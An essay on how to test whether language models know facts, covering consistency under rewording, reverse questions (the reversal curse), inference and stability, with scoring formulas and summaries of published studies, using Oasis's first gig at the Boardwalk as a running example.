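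For the reverse direction, Calderon and colleagues ask, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement for beliefs seems to apply here. As in their cup and dog example, anyone who accepts that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk should accept that the Boardwalk is where Oasis played their first gig. But to answer the question, the model also has to find the name from a different clue, and people often fail to do this with things they know. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". "Dreamt" does, and readers who get stuck already knew that it was a word and how to spell it. So accepting the reversed statement is part of knowing the fact, while producing the missing name is an expected regularity.

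A reverse question must also have only one right answer, and reversing a good direct question doesn't guarantee that. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films could have premiered there too, so the reverse question has to ask which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the festival. But a model that knows only that Cortellesi directed the film could answer this without knowing anything about the festival. A tester could check for this by leaving the festival out and seeing whether the model's answer stays the same. Some facts have no good reverse question. When the team checked whether each direct and reverse question made a valid and non-trivial pair, they had to discard 31.5 percent of the facts. In the Oasis question, only the word "famous" excludes other bands that may have started at the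 Boardwalk, and the date of the gig would exclude them better.

Someone who knows a fact should also be able to reason from it. Stalnaker's account of belief and the version of closure that covers only what a knower has competently deduced both lead us to expect this. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory for agents who don't see everything that follows from their beliefs. They assume that further "obvious" logical information becomes available as an agent's attention shifts. If that is right, a knower should reach an easy conclusion once a question brings it to mind, but need not have reached it earlier.

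A few consequences of a fact are so immediate that they are part of its meaning. Someone who said that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk but denied that Oasis had ever played a gig would not understand what they were saying. Most inferences are only regularities, meaning that people who know the fact usually make them but sometimes don't. For example, a person may know where Oasis first played and which street the club was on without ever connecting the two.

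Good questions about inference are hard to write because a model may be able to answer them without knowing the fact being tested. A model that knows Oasis came from Manchester could guess the city of their first gig without knowing the venue, so asking for the street is safer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) goes further, with practical tasks that depend on a fact, questions about what would follow if it were true, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that depend on the fact only through several steps of reasoning. With Oasis, a tester could ask for a walking tour of the band's early career, or for an estimate of how many people could have seen the first gig, which depends on the size of the club.

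The last relation is stability, which means that the answer stays the same when unrelated text is added to the prompt. If we put a paragraph about the Liverpool docks before the question of where Oasis first played, the model should still answer the Boardwalk. Adherence requires this, and so does safety if we count the longer prompt as a nearby situation. Stability is part of the meaning of "know" for the same reason that consistency across paraphrases is. A model that changes its answer because of the docks paragraph has no settled answer about where Oasis first played.

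Holding out against contradiction is only a regularity, and how firmly we should expect it depends on who is contradicting. Suppose the prompt contains a false claim that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, another Manchester club. If the claim comes from a stranger in a pub, a knower should probably ignore it. If it comes from the band's biographer, giving way may be reasonable, and a person who gives way may well have known the fact until then. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with both irrelevant statements and contradictions. If the right answer is Newton, for example, the prompt may contain true statements about Leibniz, or it may attribute false claims to sources that range from friends to academic papers.

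### One question, all of them, or a share

To score these relations we need some notation, most of which comes from Calderon and colleagues. Let $f$ be a fact and $Q_f$ the set of questions that bear on it. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the tester puts each question $q$ to it several times (eight, in their experiments). If $c_q$ answers are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

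$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}.$$

The model passes the question if $g(q)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.5. We can then say that a model knows $f$ by any of three criteria:

- **At least one:** $\exists q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>\tau$. The model passes some question about the fact.
- **All:** $\forall q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>\tau$. The model passes every question about the fact.
- **Graded share:** $S(f)=|\{q\in Q_f : g(q)>\tau\}|\,/\,|Q_f|$. The model knows the fact to the degree that it passes the questions.

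LAMA's definition of knowing requires at least one correct answer. Calderon and colleagues require correct answers to all four of their questions about a fact, two direct and two reverse. Their definition therefore covers reverse questions but not inference or stability. By their standard, a model that gives up the answer "the Boardwalk" the first time it is contradicted could still know the fact, while a person who can't name a word ending in "mt" would not know how to spell "dreamt". Fierro and colleagues point out that studies of editing facts in models often use two criteria. These studies count a fact as known before the edit if the model believes it in the ordinary sense, then judge the edit by whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased.

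Both yes-or-no criteria depend heavily on the number of questions. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It has a 66 percent chance of passing all of them if there are four, but only a 12 percent chance if there are twenty. Adding questions makes the "at least one" criterion easier to meet. A model with a 10 percent chance on each question has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one of twenty. Results from two benchmarks are comparable only if their question sets are similar.

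A graded share is less sensitive to this, but it doesn't show which questions the model failed. With nine paraphrases and one reverse question, a model that answers every paraphrase correctly but can never answer in reverse still scores 0.9. It is better to report a separate share for each relation.

Other graded measures have hidden choices too. The score that Xu and colleagues use multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question, $\hat p(q^*)$, by the geometric mean of the shares for $m$ "neighbour" questions about related facts:

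$$S_{\mathrm{NCB}}=\hat p(q^*)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(q_i)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose the tester asks about each of eight neighbours ten times. A model that always gets the main question and seven neighbours right scores 0.75 if it gets the eighth right once in ten tries, and zero if it never does. The neighbours also include loosely associated facts, so a model may score low because it doesn't know something other than the fact being tested.

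Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, do something similar for stability. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief $P$ is stable if it stays probable given any other proposition that the believer does not reject. This is an "all" criterion, and they turn it into a share:

$$\gamma(P)=\frac{|\{x\in X\setminus\{P\}:\Pr(P\mid x)>t\}|}{|X\setminus\{P\}|}.$$

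Here $X$ is the set of propositions that the model does not disbelieve, and $t$ is the probability needed for belief. In one example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Likewise, a model that hasn't ruled out the Haçienda can't have a fully stable belief about the Boardwalk, however high a probability it assigns to the Boardwalk.

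The grade $g(q)$ leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right. A model that says "the Boardwalk" once and declines to answer seven times gets a perfect grade. Calderon and colleagues report that such responses are rare in their data (under 5 percent), but a more cautious model might produce many, so a tester should report the number of refusals alongside the grades.

### Other explanations for success and failure

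No single answer shows whether the model knows the fact. The table pairs each rival explanation with a control that would help distinguish it from knowledge or ignorance.

| Result | Rival explanation | How it might happen with Oasis | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Memorised string | The model completes a sentence from Wikipedia | Ask in words that are far from the source |
| Success | Guess from word association | The model says "the Boardwalk" for any Manchester band | Take "Oasis" out of the question, or ask about other Manchester bands |
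| Success | Elimination of options | The model rules out the other clubs on a list | Ask without options, or make every option equally plausible |
| Success | Going along with the task | The model repeats a venue that the user mentioned | Leave the venue out and look for details that the task does not supply |
| Failure | Ambiguous question | The model names another band that started at the Boardwalk | Search for other right answers, then add a detail such as the date |
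| Failure | Weak inference skill | The model can't get from the club to its street | State the fact in the prompt and ask again; ask for the Boardwalk's street separately |
| Failure | Hard-to-produce name | The model describes the club but can't name it | Offer the name among several options |
| Failure | Refusal | The model says it isn't sure | Count refusals separately, then insist on an answer |
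| Failure | Deference to the user | The model agrees that it was the Haçienda | Ask again in a new conversation |

Rewording a question is a limited control for memorisation, because it exposes a memorised string only if the new wording is unlike anything in the training text. Many articles describe the first Oasis gig, so a model could memorise several versions and answer every paraphrase correctly without what we would call a grasp of the proposition.

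Multiple choice is useful when a name is hard to produce, but it lets the model succeed by elimination. One of Calderon and colleagues' facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. In the reverse question, which names Paterson and Friends Again, the model has to pick the band they formed from four options, one of which is Friends Again. A model that knew nothing about Love and Money could rule out Friends Again and guess among the other three.

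Calderon and colleagues describe how a model with thinking switched on might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s that put on new bands. The model would reach the right answer without having retained anything about the gig itself. Switching thinking off mostly prevents this for direct and reverse questions. Switching it off would be unfair for inference questions, because the version of closure that supports them gives the knower time to think.

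A practical task may not show whether a model knows a fact, because the request can supply that fact. If a user asks for the text of a plaque at the Boardwalk, the club where Oasis played their first gig, a model can write it without knowing that the claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) instructs the language model that grades the responses to decide whether a response merely accepts the framing of the task, and to look for specific details that could not have come from the task.

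### Verdicts on the Oasis fact

Suppose a tester puts these six questions to several models, having first checked that each has a single right answer:

1. *Direct:* Where did Oasis play their first gig?
2. *Reworded:* Which venue hosted the first Oasis concert?
3. *Reverse:* Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?
4. *Inference:* On which street was the club where Oasis played their first gig?
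5. *Irrelevant text:* the direct question, after a paragraph about the Liverpool docks.
6. *Contradiction:* My friend says Oasis first played at the Haçienda. Where did they play their first gig?

The patterns below are invented. The verdicts assume that answering consistently despite rewording or irrelevant text is part of what "know" means, while success on the reverse, inference and contradiction questions is a regularity that tends to accompany knowing.

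| Questions passed | At least one | All | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Knows the fact, if the controls rule out guessing |
| Direct only | Yes | No | 0.17 | Does not know it; probably a memorised sentence or a guess |
| Reverse only | Yes | No | 0.17 | Probably a guess, since Oasis is an obvious famous band from Manchester |
| All but reverse | Yes | No | 0.83 | Knows it but can't find the name from the club |
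| All but inference, though it can name the Boardwalk's street | Yes | No | 0.83 | Knows both facts and hasn't combined them |
| All but contradiction | Yes | No | 0.83 | Probably knows it and gave way to the friend |
| All but reworded | Yes | No | 0.83 | Does not clearly know it, unless the new wording confused the model |
| None, though it can complete the original Wikipedia passage | No | No | 0.00 | Has retained the fact but does not know it |
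| Refuses all six, then gets them right when pressed | No grade | No grade | No grade | Like Albert and the date of Queen Elizabeth's death |

Four of these patterns have a share of 0.83, and one of the four gets a different verdict from the rest. Someone who thinks that knowing a fact requires being able to answer in reverse would change the verdict on another, without having to dispute any of the model's answers.

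### What would count against the network

The four relations form a small nomological network only if one attribute, knowing the fact, helps explain all of them. If it does, they should tend to hold for the same facts. Suppose a model passes the reworded questions for 60 percent of a set of facts and the reverse questions for 50 percent. If the two abilities were independent, it would pass both for about 30 percent of the facts. If both depended almost entirely on knowing the fact, it would pass both for close to 50 percent.

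A high figure would not be enough, because famous facts appear more often in training data, in more wordings and in both orders, so fame alone could make the relations occur together. The comparison should therefore use facts that are about equally well known. Correlations across models are even weaker evidence, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. It would be more convincing if, within a single model, the relations correlated more strongly with one another than with things like name length or the model's tendency to refuse.

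The evidence on this is still early. Xu and colleagues found that a model's answers survived misleading prompts better when it also answered related questions well, as the network of relations predicts. Dies and colleagues found that belief strength, as measured by probes, explained less than half of the variation in belief stability, so a model's confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether its answer is stable.

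If some of these relations failed to hold even with good controls, the network of relations would have to change, and how much would depend on which one failed. Dropping the reverse question would be a small change, since the "mt" puzzle already shows that people can know something and fail to recall it when the question is reversed. It would be much more serious if models that handled every rewording still changed their answers after an irrelevant paragraph. Giving the same answer across rewordings and despite irrelevant text are both part of what "know" means, so there might then be no single state in the model for the word to describe.

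One possible replacement is Elga and Rayo's "access table", which represents a state of mind by listing the information available for each purpose. A researcher could make one for a model and report that it has the Boardwalk available for direct questions but not for reverse ones. This would be accurate, but people who say that a model knows something usually want to predict what else it can do. A user who learned that the model could name the Boardwalk when asked directly would still have to find out whether it could plan the tour.

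## Giving the same answer when the question is reworded

Paraphrase consistency is the easiest of the four relations to test, because a researcher can reword thousands of questions and count how often the answers agree. Since this consistency is part of what "know" means, a model that genuinely fails to show it for a fact does not know that fact, however high its benchmark score.

### Counting the pairs that agree

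Suppose a tester asks about one fact in $n$ wordings. These form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and pairwise consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers agree:

$$C=\frac{\text{pairs with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If a model answers four versions of the Oasis question with the Boardwalk three times and the Haçienda once, only three of the six pairs of answers agree, so the one different answer lowers $C$ from 1 to 0.5.

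Consistency is not evidence of knowledge unless the answers are also accurate. The consistency formula does not include the right answer, so a model that says "the Haçienda" all four times scores a perfect 1. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) report that BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different wordings, although the right answer is in the product's name. A baseline like LAMA's, which always gives the relation's most common object, was 100 percent consistent but right only 23.1 percent of the time.

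### Tests with sentences to complete

Elazar and colleagues built a test called ParaRel by adding paraphrases to LAMA's templates. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". The researchers took some paraphrases from Wikipedia sentences and wrote others themselves. Graduate students checked a sample and accepted 95.5 percent as paraphrases. The consistency score covers the 31 relations that allow only one right object. Models had to choose from a list of the objects that occur with each relation, which makes agreement easier.

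Even so, BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, gave the same answer for only 61.1 percent of pairs. It was right 48.1 percent of the time with LAMA's original wording, but right in every wording for only 29.5 percent of facts. Consistency varied by relation, from 92 percent on capitals to 44 percent on ownership. In one of the worse cases, the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to" with Madagascar and described him as Luxembourg-born.

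The researchers also tried to make a smaller BERT more consistent by giving it extra training that pulled its predictions for different wordings closer together, using facts from three relations. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 percent. When they left out the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training that they had run alongside the extra training, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent, so most of the consistent answers were wrong.

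ParaRel cannot show whether a model that fails ever had the fact. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, avoided this problem by teaching the model the facts before testing it. They trained RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O". They added 100,000 statements about where the same people died, so that the model could not succeed by linking each person to a single place. Once the model had memorised 98 percent of the statements, they changed the wording of the birthplace sentences.

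| Wording | Right answers |
|---|---|
| "S was born in ___", as in training | 98% |
| The same with an ellipsis | 95% |
| The same with an exclamation mark | 90% |
| "S, who is from ___" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from ___" | 20% |
| The least similar wordings, such as those with parentheses | 3–13% |

The low score for "is from" is partly excusable because the phrase doesn't always refer to a birthplace. Albert Einstein, for example, was born in Ulm but grew up in Munich. The low score with an exclamation mark is harder to excuse, because the mark doesn't change the question. Training on a few examples of the new wording recovered much of the lost accuracy. Wordings close to the original needed only 5 to 50 examples, while the least similar needed up to 500. That is too few to teach the model 100,000 birthplaces, so it must have retained the facts but been unable to retrieve them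 from the new wording.

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) later tested whether larger models would solve the problem. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, they ran Meta's LLaMA models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel. As size increased from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, consistency rose only from 67 to 71 percent, while accuracy rose from 67 to 75 percent. Atlas, a much smaller model that searches Wikipedia before answering, was 74 percent consistent with the search and 60 percent without it. Even with the search, its answers were inconsistent on about a quarter of the pairs. The gain from searching is useful to someone building a reliable system, but it isn't evidence about facts in the model's weights.

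### Thirteen models and four benchmarks

These tests mostly used older models and sentences with blanks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put ordinary questions to 13 models, including several from OpenAI's GPT family and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used samples from four benchmarks:

- SimpleQA (1,129 questions)
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (511)
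- GSM8K, school-level word problems in mathematics (989)
- MATH-500, harder mathematics problems (152)

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone. The researchers discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing as the original, and a second model checked that the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and accepted between 92 and 98 percent of them, depending on the benchmark.

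The main measure is the mismatch rate. Each answer gets a label, which for factual questions is correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question counts as a mismatch if the label for its original wording differs from the most common label across all its wordings. The table gives this rate for some of the models on factual questions, along with four measures of accuracy.

| Benchmark and model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right in at least one | Right in all | Mismatch rate |
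|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 19.1% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

Across all models and benchmarks, rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But mismatch rates reached 23.3 percent, for the smallest Qwen 3 model on MATH-500. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had a mismatch rate of 23.1 percent, even though its majority-vote accuracy was 16.9 percent with both the original and the reworded questions.

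Only some mismatches are right answers turning wrong. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the published rates imply that about 4 percent of all questions went from right to not right under the majority vote, and about 4 percent went the other way. The remaining 5 points or so of its 13.9 percent mismatch rate came from switches between answering wrongly and not attempting the question. The smallest Qwen 3 model had a mismatch rate of 9.1 percent even though it got no SimpleQA question right in the original wording. The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that names two different wrong people is labeled "incorrect" both times and counts as stable.

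Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent. Faghih and colleagues report that thinking also improved consistency, which is true of the average over the four benchmarks. But on SimpleQA alone, thinking raised the mismatch rate for four of the six model sizes (from 15.0 to 20.5 percent for the largest). Thinking helps a model get a sum right, but when the model is unsure of a name, thinking may lead it to a different guess each time.

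Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of "latent knowledge". They reason that a model is very unlikely to answer an open question correctly by chance. This is persuasive when the answer is an obscure surname, but less so when it is a year or a country, since there are fewer plausible candidates and the model gets several tries.

### Why a stable average can hide unstable answers

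Suppose a model scores 70 percent on 100 questions in wording A and 70 percent on the same questions in wording B. Many different patterns of answers would produce these scores:

| | Right in both | Right only in A | Right only in B | Wrong in both | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 42 |
| As different as possible | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

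In the bottom row, 60 of the 100 questions change between right and wrong when reworded, but average accuracy stays the same. In general, if accuracy is $p$ on both wordings, the share of questions that change can be anything from zero to $2\min(p,1-p)$.

This explains an apparent conflict between two studies from 2026. Calderon and colleagues compared scores for questions worded like Wikipedia with scores for more natural versions, and they found no significant difference between the two distributions in any of their 104 tests. Such a test would also show no significant difference for any of the three rows of the table, because it compares the scores as a whole and not the answers to each question. Their result is good evidence that neither style is harder, which is what they wanted to check. It doesn't show how many individual facts a model gets right in one style and wrong in the other.

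Even when the questions are paired, the wrong test can miss changes in the results. McNemar's test, a standard choice for paired results, compares the number of questions that are right only in A with the number right only in B. In the bottom row both numbers are 30, so the test would show no difference. The simplest remedy is to report the share of questions whose result changed.

### Harder paraphrases and attempts at a repair

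OpenAI's GPT-5, which is newer than any model in Faghih and colleagues' study, did much better than most models in a tougher test. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors. They rewarded it when DeepSeek-V3 judged a paraphrase equivalent to the original question and another model then answered the paraphrase wrongly. They then tested each model on paraphrases of questions it had originally answered correctly.

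On SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 got 9.9 percent of these questions wrong after one paraphrase, and 26.0 percent wrong after at least one of five. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 36.8 and 73.7 percent. These are close to worst cases, since users don't choose their words to make a model fail. But on TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 34.0 percent of its right answers after one paraphrase from a model without the special training, compared with 55.1 percent after one from the specially trained model.

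However, a paraphrase that subtly changes the question is an effective way to earn the reward if DeepSeek-V3, the judge, fails to detect the change. The model may therefore have partly learned to produce paraphrases that the judge wrongly accepts. The final test would not reveal this, because the same judge checked the paraphrases there.

If models can recall some facts only when a question is worded in certain ways, it should be possible to improve their answers without teaching them anything new. Faghih and colleagues tried a method called self-paraphrasing, in which they prompted each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models.

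The gains look less impressive once wrong answers are included. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent right, but also from 39.5 to 68.2 percent wrong, because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent. Qwen 3 8B showed much the same pattern. The best evidence for the method is GPT-4.1, which went from 39.4 to 41.8 percent right with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-4o got worse. The experiment had no control prompt that simply encouraged the models to answer, and such a prompt might have done as much for most of them.

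Fine-tuning gave clearer results. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, then tested it on PopQA, a different set of factual questions. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 24.3 to 23.0 percent. If the training had mainly added facts, both figures should have risen. The training seems instead to have made the model more reliable on facts it could already sometimes produce, though it was still far from reliable.

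### Other explanations for a changed answer

Paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, which is why Elazar and colleagues call theirs "quasi-paraphrases". BERT named Nissan as the company that produced a certain Nissan car but Renault as the company that created it. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one company can design a car that another builds. Hagström and colleagues point out that ParaRel's list of birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another is marked inconsistent even though the answers are compatible. They also found that clumsy sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", affected the consistency of every model they tested.

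Even a low rate of bad paraphrases can distort the share of questions a model gets right in all wordings. On SimpleQA, people agreed with Faghih and colleagues' filter 96.9 percent of the time. If the other 3.1 percent of paraphrases are bad and the errors are independent, 22 percent of sets of eight will contain at least one bad paraphrase. One is enough to stop a model from being right in all wordings, so the measured share is probably too low. The mismatch rate is affected much less, because one bad paraphrase seldom changes the majority answer.

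Faghih and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. This stricter filter made little difference for weaker models, and GPT-3.5's mismatch rate was 12.7 percent before and 12.8 percent after. But the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1. The paper concludes that the pattern stayed the same, but a good part of the better models' small instability on this benchmark may have come from the paraphrases.

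Another possibility is that the answer would have changed anyway, because models normally choose each word partly at random. Faghih and colleagues removed this randomness by making the models always pick the most probable next word. That rules out chance in the choice of words, but a model that finds the Boardwalk and the Haçienda almost equally probable will still switch between them after any small change to the prompt. A better control is to ask each wording several times. If a model is right with probability $p_1$ in one wording and $p_2$ in another, one answer to each will differ in correctness with probability

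$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1).$$

Two answers to the same wording differ with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ for the first wording and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ for the second. Subtracting the average of these from the probability that answers to different wordings differ leaves exactly $(p_1-p_2)^2$, the part due to wording. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, answers to different wordings disagree 50 percent of the time and repeated answers to the same wording disagree 34 percent of the time on average, so wording accounts for 16 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues' eight answers per question would be enough to estimate this roughly.

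A model's answer may change when a question is repeated or when it is reworded. The difference matters to someone trying to fix the model, but less to someone asking what it knows. A model that alternates between two clubs when asked the same question does not have a more settled answer than one that changes its answer when "gig" is replaced with "concert".

Consistency may also be an unfair standard for models if people don't meet it either. In opinion polls, more people will say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. But people often make up an opinion on the spot, which is not how they usually answer questions about where they were born. Elazar and colleagues say that people rarely contradict themselves about facts the way models do, but they give no figures. A fair test would put the same paraphrases to people, far enough apart that they forgot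 their earlier answers, because a model that gets each question in a new conversation can't remember its earlier ones.

People who know a fact sometimes can't recall it when a question is oddly worded, and some of the changes in models' answers resemble this. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 63.6 percent of them, up from 55.8 percent, and its wrong answers fell from 24.4 to 19.1 percent. Declining to answer a reworded question is a much weaker sign of ignorance than giving a different answer, such as changing Adriaan Pauw's birthplace from Amsterdam to Madagascar.

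## Answering the question in reverse

A model that names the Boardwalk in every wording of the Oasis question may still fail to name Oasis when the question starts from the club. This is called the reversal curse. A model trained on a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. This failure can be far more complete than those caused by rewording. Researchers understand its mechanism fairly well, but they disagree more about whether such a model knows the fact.

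### What counts as a reversal

A valid reversal of a fact swaps the names and also changes the relation. Swapping the names alone often makes a true sentence false, as when "Alice is the mother of Bob" becomes "Bob is the mother of Alice". The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", leaves out the change of relation, so taken literally it doesn't describe a failure. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, write the original fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reversal as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. If $R$ is "played their first gig at", then $R^{-1}$ is "hosted the first gig of". A model that swapped the names in every sentence without changing the relation would be making a different mistake, which they call over-reversal.

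A reverse question also needs exactly one right answer. "Who was born in Florence?" has many thousands, and reversing a question carelessly can produce one with no right answer, such as "Who is Tom Cruise the mother of?" *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives "John is tall" as an example of a sentence with no natural reversal. A training method that treated both directions alike might teach a model to write "tall is John", which is one reason developers don't use such methods.

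### Invented composers and famous parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts so that each question would have a single right answer. They used GPT-4 to make up people with unique descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and then fine-tuned other models on short sentences about them. The name always came before the description for 30 of the people, and always after it for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also included a third group whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible.

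The researchers then asked about the first two groups in wordings that the models had not seen. The table gives the results for the largest version of GPT-3.

| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent score is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name. But the reverse scores are low by any standard. Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the scoring had missed a weaker tendency towards the right answer. For the people whose names came first, they gave each model the description and compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3.

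Using larger models, switching to Meta's Llama-1, and training on 40,000 sentences all failed to improve the results. Presenting the material as instructions did not help either. Llama-1 models trained on sentences like "Answer this question with that answer" followed the instruction for more than 80 percent of new questions, but for less than 7 percent when the training sentences put the answer before the question.

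The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they failed earlier because they had to retrieve the fact from their weights, not because they misunderstood the question. The researchers gave the models three worked examples, followed by the sentence about the invented person, and asked for the reversal. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100 percent in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7 percent in one of them.

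In the best-known experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

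These two percentages have different bases, though people often quote them side by side. The 33 percent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the matching figure for the direct question is 100 percent. GPT-4 also had ten tries at each question and needed only one success, which raised the 33 percent. But a parent may have several children, and GPT-4 got no credit for naming a celebrity's sister. Its developers may also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed a similar gap, so the training is probably not the main cause. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each order appeared in the training text, so Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative.

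### Why training on one order leaves the other untouched

A very small model shows the mechanism. Suppose a model consists of a table of scores, in which $W_{ij}$ is the score for word $j$ coming straight after word $i$. The probability of $j$ after $i$ is

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{W_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{W_{ik}}}.$$

Now train it on the two-word text "Oasis Boardwalk", calling the words $A$ and $B$:

1. The model reads $A$ and predicts the next word. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is $-\log p(B\mid A)$.
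2. This loss depends only on the row of the table for words that follow $A$. Training raises $W_{AB}$ and lowers the other scores in that row.
3. The row for words that follow $B$ plays no part in the calculation, so it stays as it was.
4. The reverse question gives the model $B$ and asks for $A$, and the answer depends entirely on the row that did not change.

In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{AB}}=-\bigl(1-p(B\mid A)\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{BA}}=0.$$

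If all the scores start at zero and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, $p(B\mid A)$ climbs towards 1 while $p(A\mid B)$ stays at 1 in 50,000 throughout training. Jeon and colleagues prove this for a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) with a single layer, building on a theorem by Zhu, Huang and colleagues.

The earlier paper also covers a more realistic case, in which words are overlapping vectors and the model sees many other pairs in both orders. If the vectors are long enough, the loss on the trained order can become as small as we like while the loss on the reverse stays high. This agrees with Berglund and colleagues' finding that including a third group of people, whose facts appeared in both orders, didn't help.

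Unlike a table, a large model uses many of the same weights for different words, so training on a fact in one order could in principle affect the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns "A is B", its internal representation of A changes to include something about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but the loss doesn't reward that because the model never had to predict A from B.

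Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that models can avoid the curse even with ordinary training. They trained transformers on facts in which each person was a single unit with its own adjustable vector instead of a name spelled out in words. The models saw some facts in both orders and others in only one. On the missing reversals, they achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. The theorem about overlapping vectors doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that the vectors are fixed. When they gave each person a two-part name, standard models got none of the reversals right.

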